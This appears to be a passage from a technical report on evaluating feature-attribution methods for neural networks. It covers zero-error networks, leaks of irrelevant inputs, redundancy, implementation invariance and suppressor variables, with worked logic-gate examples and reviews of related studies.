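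Some training procedures keep the loss above zero. Ishida and colleagues choose a positive "flood level" b and replace the usual loss J with |J − b| + b, so that training lowers the loss when it is above b and raises it when it is below. Accuracy on the training data can still be perfect if b is not too large. In their experiments, the method improved performance on new data, so a developer who only wants good predictions may have a reason to avoid zero loss.

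Even a reported loss of exactly zero may be a rounding error. Classifiers usually compute one output per class, and with two classes the difference between the outputs serves as f(x). *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains that standard software calculates the loss as log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. If m is large enough, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. This happens above a margin of about 16.6 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic, and 5.5 in bf16, a less precise 16-bit format. Network A multiplied by 24 has a margin of 16.8 on its weakest inputs, so standard 32-bit code would report a loss of exactly zero on all eight inputs, despite a leak of 14.4. The paper's corrected formula would return a tiny positive number instead.

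### Between valid inputs and inside the network

Zero squared error removes the leak at valid inputs, but not necessarily anywhere else. A second example, network B, first combines the three inputs into a single sum:

$$s = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$$

This sum has a different value for each of the eight valid inputs: −7, −5, −3 and so on up to 7. The two lowest values belong to the inputs with x1 = x2 = −1, whose label is −1. All the others belong to inputs with the label 1. The output is

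$$f_B(x) = -1 + \max(0,\ s + 5) - \max(0,\ s + 3)$$

which is −1 when s is −5 or less, 1 when s is −3 or more, and a straight slope in between. Network B therefore returns exactly the right label on every valid input. Its squared error is zero, and changing x3 from −1 to 1 at any valid input has no effect.

At x1 = −1 and x2 = 0, which is not a valid input, the output is −1 if x3 = −1 and 1 if x3 = 1. Integrated Gradients detects this dependence on x3 because its path from the baseline (−1, −1, −1) to the input (1, 1, 1) crosses the slope. It gives x3 a score of 2/7 (about 0.29) out of a total of 2. The Shapley calculation from the first section uses only valid inputs and gives x3 a score of exactly 0. Both scores describe network B accurately because the two methods evaluate it at different points.

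Both internal units of network B, max(0, s + 5) and max(0, s + 3), also respond to x3. At valid inputs, their responses either cancel or stay at zero. The general construction by Zhang and colleagues also starts from one weighted sum that separates all the examples, so a network can fit a table perfectly even when irrelevant inputs feed into every unit.

Even if x3 has no effect on the output at or between valid inputs, the internal units can still depend on it. For example, the formula 1 − max(0, −x1 − x2) from the first section does not contain x3. Suppose we add two units that both compute max(0, x3), with output weights of 0.3 and −0.3. They cancel everywhere, so x3 has no effect on the output at any input, valid or not. Methods that use only the output or its gradient with respect to the inputs give x3 a score of 0. But a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes relevance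 only through positive contributions would assign x3 some relevance when x3 = 1, because it includes the unit with weight 0.3 and leaves out the one that cancels it.

The implication does hold in the other direction. If no internal unit responds to x3, and x3 has no direct connection to the output, the output cannot respond to x3. Such a network can still be inaccurate. For example, a network that returns x1 has no leak and no internal response to x3, but it is wrong whenever x1 = −1 and x2 = 1.

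### The condition that Schwenke and Atzmueller ask for

Schwenke and Atzmueller ask for what this report calls zero loss on every valid input. Their phrase "0 error" could by itself mean perfect accuracy, but they also want the error function itself to be zero.

The effect of this condition depends on the loss function. With hinge loss, a network could meet the condition and still leak heavily, while with cross-entropy no network can meet it exactly. Squared error, or another loss that is zero only when output and label are equal, fits Schwenke and Atzmueller's purpose best because they are concerned about the gap between outputs and labels.

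Requiring exactly zero error, rather than a very small error, also matters. A tiny squared error limits the size of the leak at valid inputs, but even very small scores for irrelevant inputs can correlate strongly with the scores of relevant inputs.

For some scoring methods, even exactly zero squared error is too weak a condition. The highest correlations in the ANDOR experiments came from backpropagation-based methods, which use gradients at points between valid inputs or the values of internal units. Network B has zero squared error on every valid input, yet x3 affects it between those inputs and in its internal units. An evaluator can expect Integrated Gradients to give an irrelevant input a score of zero only if the network has no leak along the whole path from the baseline to the input being explained. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the safest choice is a network whose internal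 units do not respond to the irrelevant input.

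## Why zero error would separate the method's mistakes from the network's

The case for testing scoring methods on zero-error networks rests on a short argument:

1. Relevance scores describe the network. The scores from a good method reflect what the network does, including its mistakes.
2. Evaluators usually compare the scores with the task reference.
3. A mismatch can therefore arise in two ways: the network departs from the task, or the method departs from the network.
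4. If the network does not depart from the task, the whole mismatch comes from the method.

For a single input with score s, the argument amounts to this equation:

$$s - r_{\text{task}} = (s - r_{\text{network}}) + (r_{\text{network}} - r_{\text{task}})$$

Here r_task is the input's relevance according to the task reference, and r_network is its relevance according to the network reference. The first bracket is the method's share of the mismatch and the second is the network's. An evaluator who knows only the left side of the equation cannot calculate either share. A zero-error network is supposed to make the second bracket zero.

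Network A from the previous section outputs OR(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3 and gets all eight decisions right. At (1, 1, 1) its output is 1.3, and its average output over all inputs is 0.5, so the Shapley values sum to 0.8. The OR part gives 0.25 each to x1 and x2, as before. Revealing that x3 is 1 raises the expected output by 0.3 whatever else is known, so x3 scores 0.30. A faultless method therefore ranks the irrelevant input first. The task reference for the three inputs is 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the mismatch of 0.30 on x3 comes entirely from the network.

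The method's error and the network's error can also cancel. Suppose a crude method sets the score of x3 to zero and returns 0.25, 0.25 and 0 for network A. These scores match the task reference perfectly, although they omit x3's real influence on the network's output. An evaluator using the task reference would prefer this method to the exact calculation.

### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) names this difficulty and defines it more generally in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. The blame problem arises whenever scores do badly in a test and the evaluator cannot tell whether the scoring method or the model is responsible. He sorts the commonly used tests into five families and finds the problem in four of them.

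One of the four compares scores with a reference built into synthetic data, as the logic-gate experiments do. The objection is that it is hard to prove that the network learned the relevance its designers intended. In one example, the data form several clusters of points, and the designers declared the horizontal coordinate irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network uses that coordinate to separate the cluster from its neighbour. A method that gives the coordinate a high score therefore fails the test even though it describes the network correctly.

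Tests that alter the input have the same weakness. Akhavan Rahnama describes an evaluator blanking out the bird's body in a photograph of an indigo bunting. The network still predicts a bird, which counts against any method that scored the body highly. But the network may simply respond badly to pictures with a blank region. Retraining a new network on altered inputs avoids this problem but adds another possible source of error, because the new network may not work like the original. This objection also applies to the retrained networks that Schwenke and Atzmueller used to measure double class assignment, although they counted only rows on which both networks agreed.

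One of the remaining two families compares scores before and after randomising the network's weights, but randomising may leave more of the network's abilities intact than the evaluator assumes. The other compares scores with human reasoning, though people may solve the task differently from the network.

The fifth family escapes the problem by testing methods on models simple enough to read. Logistic regression, for example, predicts the logarithm of the odds of a class as a weighted sum:

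$$\log\frac{P(\text{class})}{1 - P(\text{class})} = \sum_m w_m x_m$$

Input m contributes w_m·x_m to this sum, so an evaluator can take that product as its reference score. The reference comes from the model itself, so it remains valid even if the model is inaccurate.

Akhavan Rahnama concedes that this remedy has limits. Researchers developed scoring methods for models nobody can read, and a method that succeeds on a weighted sum may fail on a neural network. Each kind of readable model also needs its own reference.

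The choice of reference matters even for a weighted sum. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives exactly w_m·x_m, while the Shapley value is w_m times the difference between x_m and its average. If the average is not zero, an exact Shapley calculation fails a test that uses w_m·x_m as the reference. In Akhavan Rahnama's example, a logistic regression trained on 1,000 points, four ways of evaluating scores imply different references for the same model. Only two of them assign every point the same relevance.

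Using a zero-error network is another way to tell the method's mistakes from the network's. The test still studies a neural network, but the network's behaviour is known because it always gives the correct output for the task. Networks built by hand can combine both approaches.

### How many logic-gate failures could be the network's?

In the logic-gate tests, a row counts as a failure when a needed input ranks below an irrelevant one. Network A produces such failures even with exact Shapley values. If the evaluator ignores the minus signs, x3 scores 0.30 in every row and outranks both relevant inputs in the two rows where x1 and x2 are both 1. The failure rate is therefore two rows in eight, or 25%, even though the method is not at fault.

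A leak can make an irrelevant input score highest only if it is large enough. Suppose that every output is within d of its label. Then the Shapley value of x3 is at most d, and the scores of x1 and x2 are within d of their scores for the exact function. At x1 = x2 = 1, those exact scores are 0.25 each, so an irrelevant input can score highest there only if d is greater than 0.125.

In larger tasks, smaller network errors can change how the inputs rank. In the smallest of the original ANDOR tasks with AND as the top gate, only 24 of 256 rows are true, so the average label is about −0.81. When all the inputs are −1, the label is −1, and the Shapley values sum to only about −0.19. Each of the six relevant inputs either lowers the expected output or leaves it unchanged, and a1 and a2 receive equal scores by symmetry, so neither score can exceed 0.094 in size, even though either input alone determines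 the label in this row. If a network adds 0.1·b1 to the correct label, the irrelevant input b1 scores 0.1 in size and outranks both. The network's output in this row is then −1.1, which still gives the correct decision.

Double class assignment, in which the scores of irrelevant inputs reveal the class, can also come from the network. For example, a network with output OR(x1, x2)·(1 + 0.3·x3) produces 1.3, 0.7, −0.7 and −1.3, and classifies every input correctly. When x3 is 1, its exact Shapley value is 0.20 or 0.25 if the label is 1, and −0.05 if the label is −1. The score of x3 therefore reveals the class even though the method has made no error.

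In principle, then, leaks could account for any of the failures that Schwenke and Atzmueller counted. But over all rows, without balancing the classes, Integrated Gradients failed in 24.6% of cases and GradCAM++ in 52.6% on the same kinds of network. The networks alone therefore cannot explain the gap of 28 points, which reflects a fault in at least one method or a difference in how the two methods define relevance. The remaining 24.6% could come from the networks or the methods.

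Some evidence suggests that the networks contribute to the mistakes. Full double class assignment varied widely around its average, and Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that this is due to internal differences between networks that do not affect accuracy. Without measurements of the leaks, nobody can calculate what percentage of the mistakes comes from the networks.

### Zero error on valid inputs is not enough for every method

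The fourth step of the argument assumes that a zero-error network does not depart from the task. Zero squared error guarantees this at every valid input. A method that uses only the network's outputs at valid inputs therefore gives the same scores as it would if applied to the labelling rule itself, but many methods also use points that are not valid inputs.

Network B in the previous section showed Integrated Gradients picking up behaviour between valid inputs. Another example, network C, shows how many other procedures can do the same. Its output is

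$$f_C(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_1x_2 + 0.6(1 - x_3^2)\,x_1$$

The first four terms equal OR at every valid input. The last term is zero when x3 is −1 or 1, so network C returns exactly the right label for all eight valid inputs. At x3 = 0, which is not a valid value, the last term becomes 0.6·x1.

Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to the input (1, 1, 1) follows the points (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The three scores are

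$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \bigl[0.5 - 0.5\alpha + 0.6(1-\alpha^2)\bigr]\,d\alpha = 0.65$$

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 (0.5 - 0.5\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.25 \qquad \mathrm{IG}_3 = \int_0^1 -1.2\,\alpha^2\,d\alpha = -0.40$$

The scores add up to 0.5, as they should, because the output rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 1. Without the last term of the formula, they would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Choosing a valid baseline does not help, because x3 scores −0.80 when the baseline is (−1, −1, −1).

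The next table applies several procedures to network C at (1, 1, 1):

| Procedure | Where it evaluates the network | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, averaging over −1 and 1 for hidden inputs | Valid inputs only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Switching one input to its other valid value | Valid inputs only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, with 0 for hidden inputs | Points containing zeros | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
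| Replacing one input with 0 | Points containing a zero | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Plain gradient | The immediate surroundings of (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0) | The line from the baseline | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.40 |

Both procedures that stay on valid inputs give x3 a score of 0. The other four give it a negative score, and two of them put all the relevance on x3. The plain gradient does so even though (1, 1, 1) is a valid input, because a slope depends on the network's output at nearby points. A loss computed only at valid inputs does not constrain these slopes, or the output when an evaluator replaces an input with a neutral-looking value such as 0.

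Shapley methods stay on valid inputs if the user fills in hidden inputs from real rows and every combination of values is valid, as in the ANDOR tables, but may otherwise use invalid ones. The same holds for permutation importance. On ordinary data, shuffling can combine one patient's height with another's weight into a person who could not exist. Attention scores, GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation rely on the network's internal values, which zero error does not determine either.

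All the scores in the table are correct. Network C depends on x3 between valid inputs, and Integrated Gradients measures that dependence correctly. An evaluator who knew that the network had zero error and followed the argument to its conclusion would wrongly blame the method.

Network C also reproduces the pattern that prompted the call for zero error. From the zero baseline, the Integrated Gradients score of x3 is −0.4·x1 in every row, and across the eight rows it correlates at −0.96 with the score of x1. If the evaluator takes absolute values, the correlation disappears, but the score of x3 is still 0.40 in every row.

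### Comparing scores with the network instead

An evaluator can also accept the network's errors and switch to the network reference, which doesn't require a zero-error network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues obtain this reference by intervention. On network A, intervening on x3 reveals the leak of 0.6, so this irrelevant input should receive a nonzero score.

The most obvious drawback of the approach is that it requires control over the data. Removing a wing from a real photograph leaves a gap that the evaluator has to fill, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed cleanly. The training data in the bird collection they build on include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the network was trained on. The tabular dataset has about four million rows for just three inputs. Because the framework depends on such data, it tests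 scoring methods on networks trained for the purpose and cannot simply be applied to a hospital's existing network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard these tests as a complement to evaluation on real applications.

Altering one part at a time also misses redundancy, as permutation importance did on the OR task. For network A at (1, 1, 1), the reference values for the three inputs are 0, 0 and 0.6. Exact Shapley values of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30 would score lower for crediting x1 and x2, although those two inputs together decide the class. Altering groups of inputs would solve this, but even eight inputs have 255 possible groups.

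Whether a score looks wrong also depends on the intervention used to check it. On network C, switching x3 to its other valid value has no effect on the output, which makes the Integrated Gradients score of −0.40 look like an error. Setting x3 to 0 instead raises the output by 0.6, which makes the same score look roughly right.

The ranking of methods can also depend on how agreement is measured. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on the bird silhouettes, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. LIME came last on a measure of overlap between two sets of scores, with 0.29, while Integrated Gradients tied for first with 0.38. On a measure of how well the scores separate relevant regions from others, LIME came first with 0.93, and Integrated Gradients got 0.51, about the level of random scores. LIME probably did well on the second measure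 because it worked on image segments that already separated the bird from the background.

A zero-error network would leave most of these choices open, since correct methods disagree about x1 and x2 even on the exact OR function, but it would help with irrelevant inputs such as x3. In network A, x3 has an influence, so the evaluator must decide whether its proper score is 0.30, 0.60 or something else. The only correct score is 0 if x3 has no influence at any point that Shapley values, permutation importance or Integrated Gradients use.

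Intervention is an easier way to answer the question left open by the ANDOR experiments. Schwenke and Atzmueller have published their code, so other researchers could train the same kinds of network and measure the leaks directly. They would then know which networks leak and whether the strange scores are more common in those networks.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The question of whether a mistake comes from the method or the network also arises with photographs, where zero error is out of reach. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In a balanced version, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. A third version had no watermarks.

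The networks' performance depended on both the training data and the test data. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a network ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking:

| Training data | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
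| Watermarks mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row rely on the watermark and do much worse when it stops predicting the class. Those in the second row do about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and applied five scoring methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. When the watermark was present, its pixels scored about twice the average, whatever data the network was trained on. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its relative score, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained at most 3% of the variation between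 the first two groups of networks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges in the test picture, and little on what the network learned.

One objection is that the networks make mistakes, so they may really respond to the watermark. This is plausible for the networks that never saw a watermark in training. Their AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appear on half of each class, and to 0.85 when they appear mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore affects their outputs, and the larger drop suggests that it pushes them towards "cat". These networks also gave the watermark the highest scores. When the comparison includes them, the training data explain up to 33% of the variation, so the 3% figure does not hold for every pair of groups.

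The reply is weaker for the other two groups. One group clearly uses the watermark to choose a class and the other shows no sign of doing so, yet their scores barely differ. A second experiment showed this mismatch more clearly by changing the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. The AUROC of networks that had learned to use brightness fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Yet four of the five methods assigned about the same share of relevance to brightness regardless of the training data. Such comparisons don't need a zero-error network, because they rely on a known difference between networks.

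The methods can still be partly defended. A network trained on balanced data may have to use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. The individual pixels would then matter, even though the watermark as a whole would not favour either class. Clark and colleagues rejected this as the main explanation because the watermark scored even higher in networks that had never learned to subtract it. But they averaged the absolute values of the pixel scores, so positive and negative scores that would have cancelled were added together. This makes a network that removes the watermark look more like one that relies on it.

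The way the scores are defined may also explain part of the result. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values, newly trained networks performed about as well as before. Yet for most networks, Integrated Gradients now gave the watermark lower scores than the same area without it. The method multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a baseline of zero favours bright pixels under the usual coding but not under the reversed one. The network has made no mistake and the scores are calculated correctly, but they are misleading for someone who reads them as a list of what the network relies on.

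The paired pictures would allow a more direct test, because the difference between a network's outputs with and without the watermark is the network reference for the watermark as a whole. The study's main text compares AUROC between test sets but does not compare this difference with the scores for each picture. If the watermark still received twice the average score in pictures where it hardly changed the output, the networks' overall reliance on it could not explain those scores.

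## What correct predictions leave undecided about relevance

If the data allow two ways to reach the right answer, correct predictions do not show which one a network uses. Anyone who checks relevance scores against the task reference is therefore assuming that a network that is always right uses the inputs the task's designer had in mind, and the blame argument in the previous section depends on the same assumption.

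### Two features that give the same answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *AttributionLab* with two training images. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other shows a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The designers counted both objects in each image as relevant, and the trained network classified both images correctly. The researchers then tested the network on versions of each image that contained only the edge object or only the central object. It classified both edge versions correctly but only one of the two central versions, which is no better than guessing.

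They conclude that the network completely ignored the central objects. This goes slightly too far. A network with the output 2e + 0.5c + 0.6, where e and c are 1 for one class, −1 for the other, and 0 if the edge or central object is missing, would produce the same results, because without an edge object its output is 1.1 or 0.1, both above zero. Yet changing the central object's class changes the output by 1. Whether the network ignores the central object or uses it slightly, a scoring method that gives that object little or no relevance may be correct, but a test based on the designers' list would count this as a mistake.

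Zhou and colleagues found the reverse mistake in a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues. In its pictures of dogs and birds, each animal always appears on its own type of background. Adebayo and colleagues found that a network did well on the backgrounds alone, and concluded that correct scores should fall only on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and got high accuracy from the backgrounds alone, from the animals alone and from the complete pictures. A method that highlights the dog may therefore be right. Zhou and colleagues add that cutting out the dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the background still contains information about the animal.

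Redundancy in the data made the designers' list too long in the first case and too short in the second. In the simplest form of redundancy, x1 and x2 have the same value in every example, and the label equals that value. The functions x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 then all have zero squared error on the data. If the Shapley calculation fills in −1 and 1 equally often for hidden inputs, the scores at (1, 1) are 1 and 0 for the first function, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for the third. Each pair of scores is correct for its function. Zhang, Li and colleagues use the statistician Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models are equally accurate but use different information.

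Generating every combination of inputs, as in the ANDOR tables, removes this ambiguity because the designer must also label (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the label is x1, the function x2 gets both wrong, and (x1 + x2)/2 returns 0, which matches neither label. More generally, for every relevant input, the complete table contains two rows that differ only in that input and have different labels. A network must respond to that input to get both rows right. Perfect accuracy on the complete table therefore proves that a network uses every relevant input in at least some rows, even if its loss is not zero. But the network may also use other inputs. Network A, for example, responds to x3 and still gets every row right.

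No complete table exists for photographs, but Zhou and colleagues found a partial substitute. They randomly relabeled pictures of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then altered the pictures with one of the new labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network can beat guessing on new pictures only by using the region where such an alteration may appear. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95%.

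For these networks, Zhou and colleagues expected nearly all the relevance to fall in that region. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69% there, in regions that covered 40% of the picture. Part of the other 31% could be correct, because high accuracy shows that a network uses the region but not that it ignores the rest of the picture.

### Redundant inputs in a single row

A complete truth table shows which inputs an error-free network must use for at least some predictions, but a relevance score concerns a single prediction. When x1 and x2 are both 1, either is enough to make x1 OR x2 true, so the table cannot show which one the network relies on in that row.

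Schwenke and Atzmueller allow for this by listing several smallest sets for such a row. They call these the minimal sets, and the maximal set contains every input that carries evidence for the label. Their main tests use minimal sets, so a method passes if it ranks every input in any one of these sets above the irrelevant inputs.

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, prefer a graded measure, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that someone has to change before changing this one makes a difference. An input that can never make a difference in this way gets 0. The next table compares these references with the Shapley values for OR:

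| x1 | x2 | Minimal sets | Maximal set | Responsibility of x1 and x2 | Shapley values of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 alone, or x2 alone | x1 and x2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | x1 | x1 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and −0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | x1 and x2 | x1 and x2 | 1 and 1 | −0.75 and −0.75 |

In the first row, which methods pass depends on the choice of reference. Suppose one method gives x1 and x2 their Shapley values, a second gives them 1 and 0, and a third gives both 0, as permutation importance does for this input. A test based on minimal sets accepts the first two methods, while a test based on the maximal set accepts only the first. If the reference is the set of single inputs that could change the answer, only the third method passes.

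Tritscher and colleagues (2020) trained networks to 100% accuracy on a few handwritten logical formulas and counted how often a method's highest-scoring inputs were exactly the relevant ones. According to Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, this benchmark treated an input as relevant if changing it alone would change the result of its gate. When both inputs of an OR gate are true, neither meets this condition, but Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object that both still matter.

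Schwenke and Atzmueller also say that Tritscher and colleagues mishandled redundancy, but describe the rule as an approximation of the maximal set, which would include both inputs. The two descriptions agree only if an input counted as relevant because it could determine its gate's output alone, and in that case the objection from Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues does not apply.

Schwenke and Atzmueller think that Yalcin and colleagues (2021) handled redundancy better. But the 2021 benchmark is one of the benchmarks they fault for inaccurate models and missing input combinations, which meant that its reference described the dataset rather than what the models did. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues similarly criticize several synthetic benchmarks for tabular data that define relevance independently of the model. The minimal sets in the ANDOR experiments share this weakness, although complete tables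 and accurate networks reduce it.

The degree of responsibility has its own bias as a reference. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use it to evaluate B-ReX, a new scoring method they designed to approximate it. In one test on three-variable formulas, B-ReX picked out the right inputs in 75% of cases, compared with 40% for Shapley values. Some of this difference must come from the choice of reference, since even exact Shapley values differ from responsibility on a single OR gate.

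### One function, several mechanisms

For OR at (1, 1), there are two simple lines of reasoning: "x1 is true, so the answer is true" and the same with x2. Two small networks can represent these lines:

$$x_1 + \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$$

Both formulas return the larger of the two inputs, so they agree with OR on every valid input and with each other on all other inputs. At (1, 1), the internal unit is 0 in both networks, and the output of 1 comes directly from x1 in the first network and x2 in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives x1 and x2 scores of 1 and 0 in the first network, and 0 and 1 in the second. The Shapley value of each input is 0.25 in both networks.

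No test of their outputs could distinguish these two networks, so an evaluator has to look inside a network to learn which line of reasoning it follows. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by inferring an algorithm from the network's internal units. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the field's criteria single out one algorithm (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). They trained a network with two internal layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two inputs, then ran two searches on it.

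In the first search, they tried every possible subnetwork and kept the 85 that still made every decision correctly without the rest of the network. For each one, they listed every way to label the units as logic gates that fit the units' values, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total. In the second search, they started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the units' values from one example into another and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed this test perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

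These explanations all describe one network, so the counts do not mean that it contains thousands of separate mechanisms. Some of the explanations differ very little. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues list in detail, two units compute NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and NOR (true only if both are false). In one explanation, a later unit computes "NAND or NOR", and in another it copies NAND. These would give different results only if NAND were false and NOR true, which would require both inputs to be true and false at once. Because of this redundancy, the later unit never receives that combination, and the data fit both explanations equally well.

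When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the internal layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000, counting only networks in which the search found any. None of their networks had exactly one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also tested whether imperfect training caused the multiple explanations, since they normally stopped training when the loss was low but not zero. They varied the stopping point from a loss of 0.1 down to 0.000001. At 0.00001 and below, modestly fewer formulas matched the network, but the number of mappings per formula did not change. The first kind of search found fewer explanations only at the highest loss, 0.1. A zero-error network is therefore unlikely to have a single explanation under these criteria.

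For XOR, this ambiguity barely affects which inputs count as relevant, because the answer requires both inputs whatever the mechanism. It matters more for OR at (1, 1), where the evaluator might hope to use the mechanism to choose between the two minimal sets. Stricter criteria might narrow the choice, and Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

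### Equal networks with unequal scores

Implementation invariance is the principle that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same relevance scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates it for the two OR networks above. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with multiplication, which transformers use to compute attention. The function is y = x1·x2·x3, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24. The paper tests a version of the method that divides a product's relevance equally between its two factors.

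| Order of multiplication | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, x3 gets half of the 24, and x1 and x2 share the rest. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets half. Leave-one-out, which sets one input to zero and records the change in output, gives every input 24 in both cases.

You et al. then tested the effect on small pictures of handwritten digits. They built two simplified attention networks with the same weights and an accuracy of about 85%, which differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. The two networks' relevance-propagation scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients scores matched perfectly. You et al. note that ordinary transformers have another operation between the two multiplications, so they cannot be compared directly in this way.

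Relevance scores can agree between equal networks and still be wrong. In the same experiment, Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, and relevance propagation had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference because, like other methods that alter one input at a time, it misses redundancy.

Integrated Gradients can also give different scores to networks that compute the same function when a slope does not exist. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x1 equals x2, so both OR networks have a kink at every point. Common software sets the slope of max(0, z) to zero at z = 0. Integrated Gradients then assigns 1 and 0 to the inputs of the first network, and 0 and 1 to those of the second.

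Whether such differences are faults depends on what the scores are for. In the OR networks, the scores arguably show correctly where the output came from. That argument is weaker for the product, because the order of multiplication hardly makes x3 twice as relevant as x1. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of image benchmarks, also found inconsistent scores for different network designs under equivalent conditions. However, trained networks of different designs may compute different functions, so the scoring methods may not be the cause of the inconsistency.

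### An input that helps without predicting

Redundancy creates too many ways to be right. In another kind of task there is no choice about which inputs to use, but researchers disagree about whether one of them is relevant. Let y be the label and s a disturbance, each −1 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The network receives x1 = y + s and x2 = s. It can recover the label exactly by subtraction:

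$$y = x_1 - x_2$$

The input x2 alone gives no information about the label, because y is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of s. A network that uses only x1 can be right 75% of the time, because x1 determines the label when it is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0. A network with zero error therefore has to use x2 to determine the label when x1 is 0. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable, because it helps remove a disturbance from another input.

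The next table shows two versions of the Shapley values for the exact predictor. The first fills in hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones and gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0). The second fills in hidden inputs only with values that occur together with the visible ones.

| y | s | x1 | x2 | First version, x1 and x2 | Second version, x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
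| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and −1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 and 1 | −1 and 0 |

When x1 is 0, the first version assigns all the relevance to x2, although x2 is statistically independent of the label. The second version assigns no relevance to x2 when x1 alone determines the label, and half of it otherwise.

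In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that such scores are misleading. They propose that a method should give an input a non-zero score only if the input is statistically associated with the label, a condition they call the statistical association property. Their argument starts from what people want to do with relevance scores. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good network may use age to correct for this. A doctor who saw a high score for age might reject a sound network, and a researcher might look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease. Similarly, a high score for gender need not mean that a network discriminates by gender, because the network may be removing the effect of gender from another input.

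The scores can also be large. In one of their examples, x1 contains the label plus noise, and x2 contains only noise that correlates with the noise in x1. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier gives x2 slightly more weight than x1.

Most popular methods violate the proposed condition. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the scores on a task with two inputs and correlated noise, and found that most of the methods they studied gave the suppressor a non-zero score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found the same in simulations with methods such as SHAP, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation. According to the 2021 paper, the practical effect is hard to estimate and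 may vary considerably between fields.

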